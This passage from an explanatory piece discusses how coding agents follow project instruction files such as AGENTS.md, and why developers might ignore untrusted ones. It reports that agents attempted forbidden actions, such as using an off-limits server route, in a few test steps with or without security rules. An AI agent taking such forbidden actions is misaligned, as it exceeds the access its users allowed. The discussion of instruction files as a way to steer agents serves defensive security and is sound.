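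Agents do follow such lines. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. So a file may strongly influence which commands the agent runs even if it barely improves the work.

Ignoring a file also means losing any security rules in it. Dhuri tested whether such rules kept agents from doing forbidden things, such as using a server route marked off limits. Agents attempted something forbidden in three of 45 steps without the file and two of 45 with it. These are too few attempts to show whether the rules helped.

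A team that ignored only unmerged instructions would lose very little, since most of its files are already on the main branch. It would mainly give up the convenience of testing new instructions before merging them, which GitHub wanted to provide. Someone with write access could still run that test deliberately.

A developer trying out a stranger's project would have to ignore the whole file, because the stranger decides what to merge. Claude Code has a managed-only setting that leaves out a project's instruction files at launch, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It also leaves out the developer's personal instruction files, so few people will want it on all the time. But someone fixing one bug in the mapping library could turn it on, read AGENTS.md themselves and copy the test command into their request.
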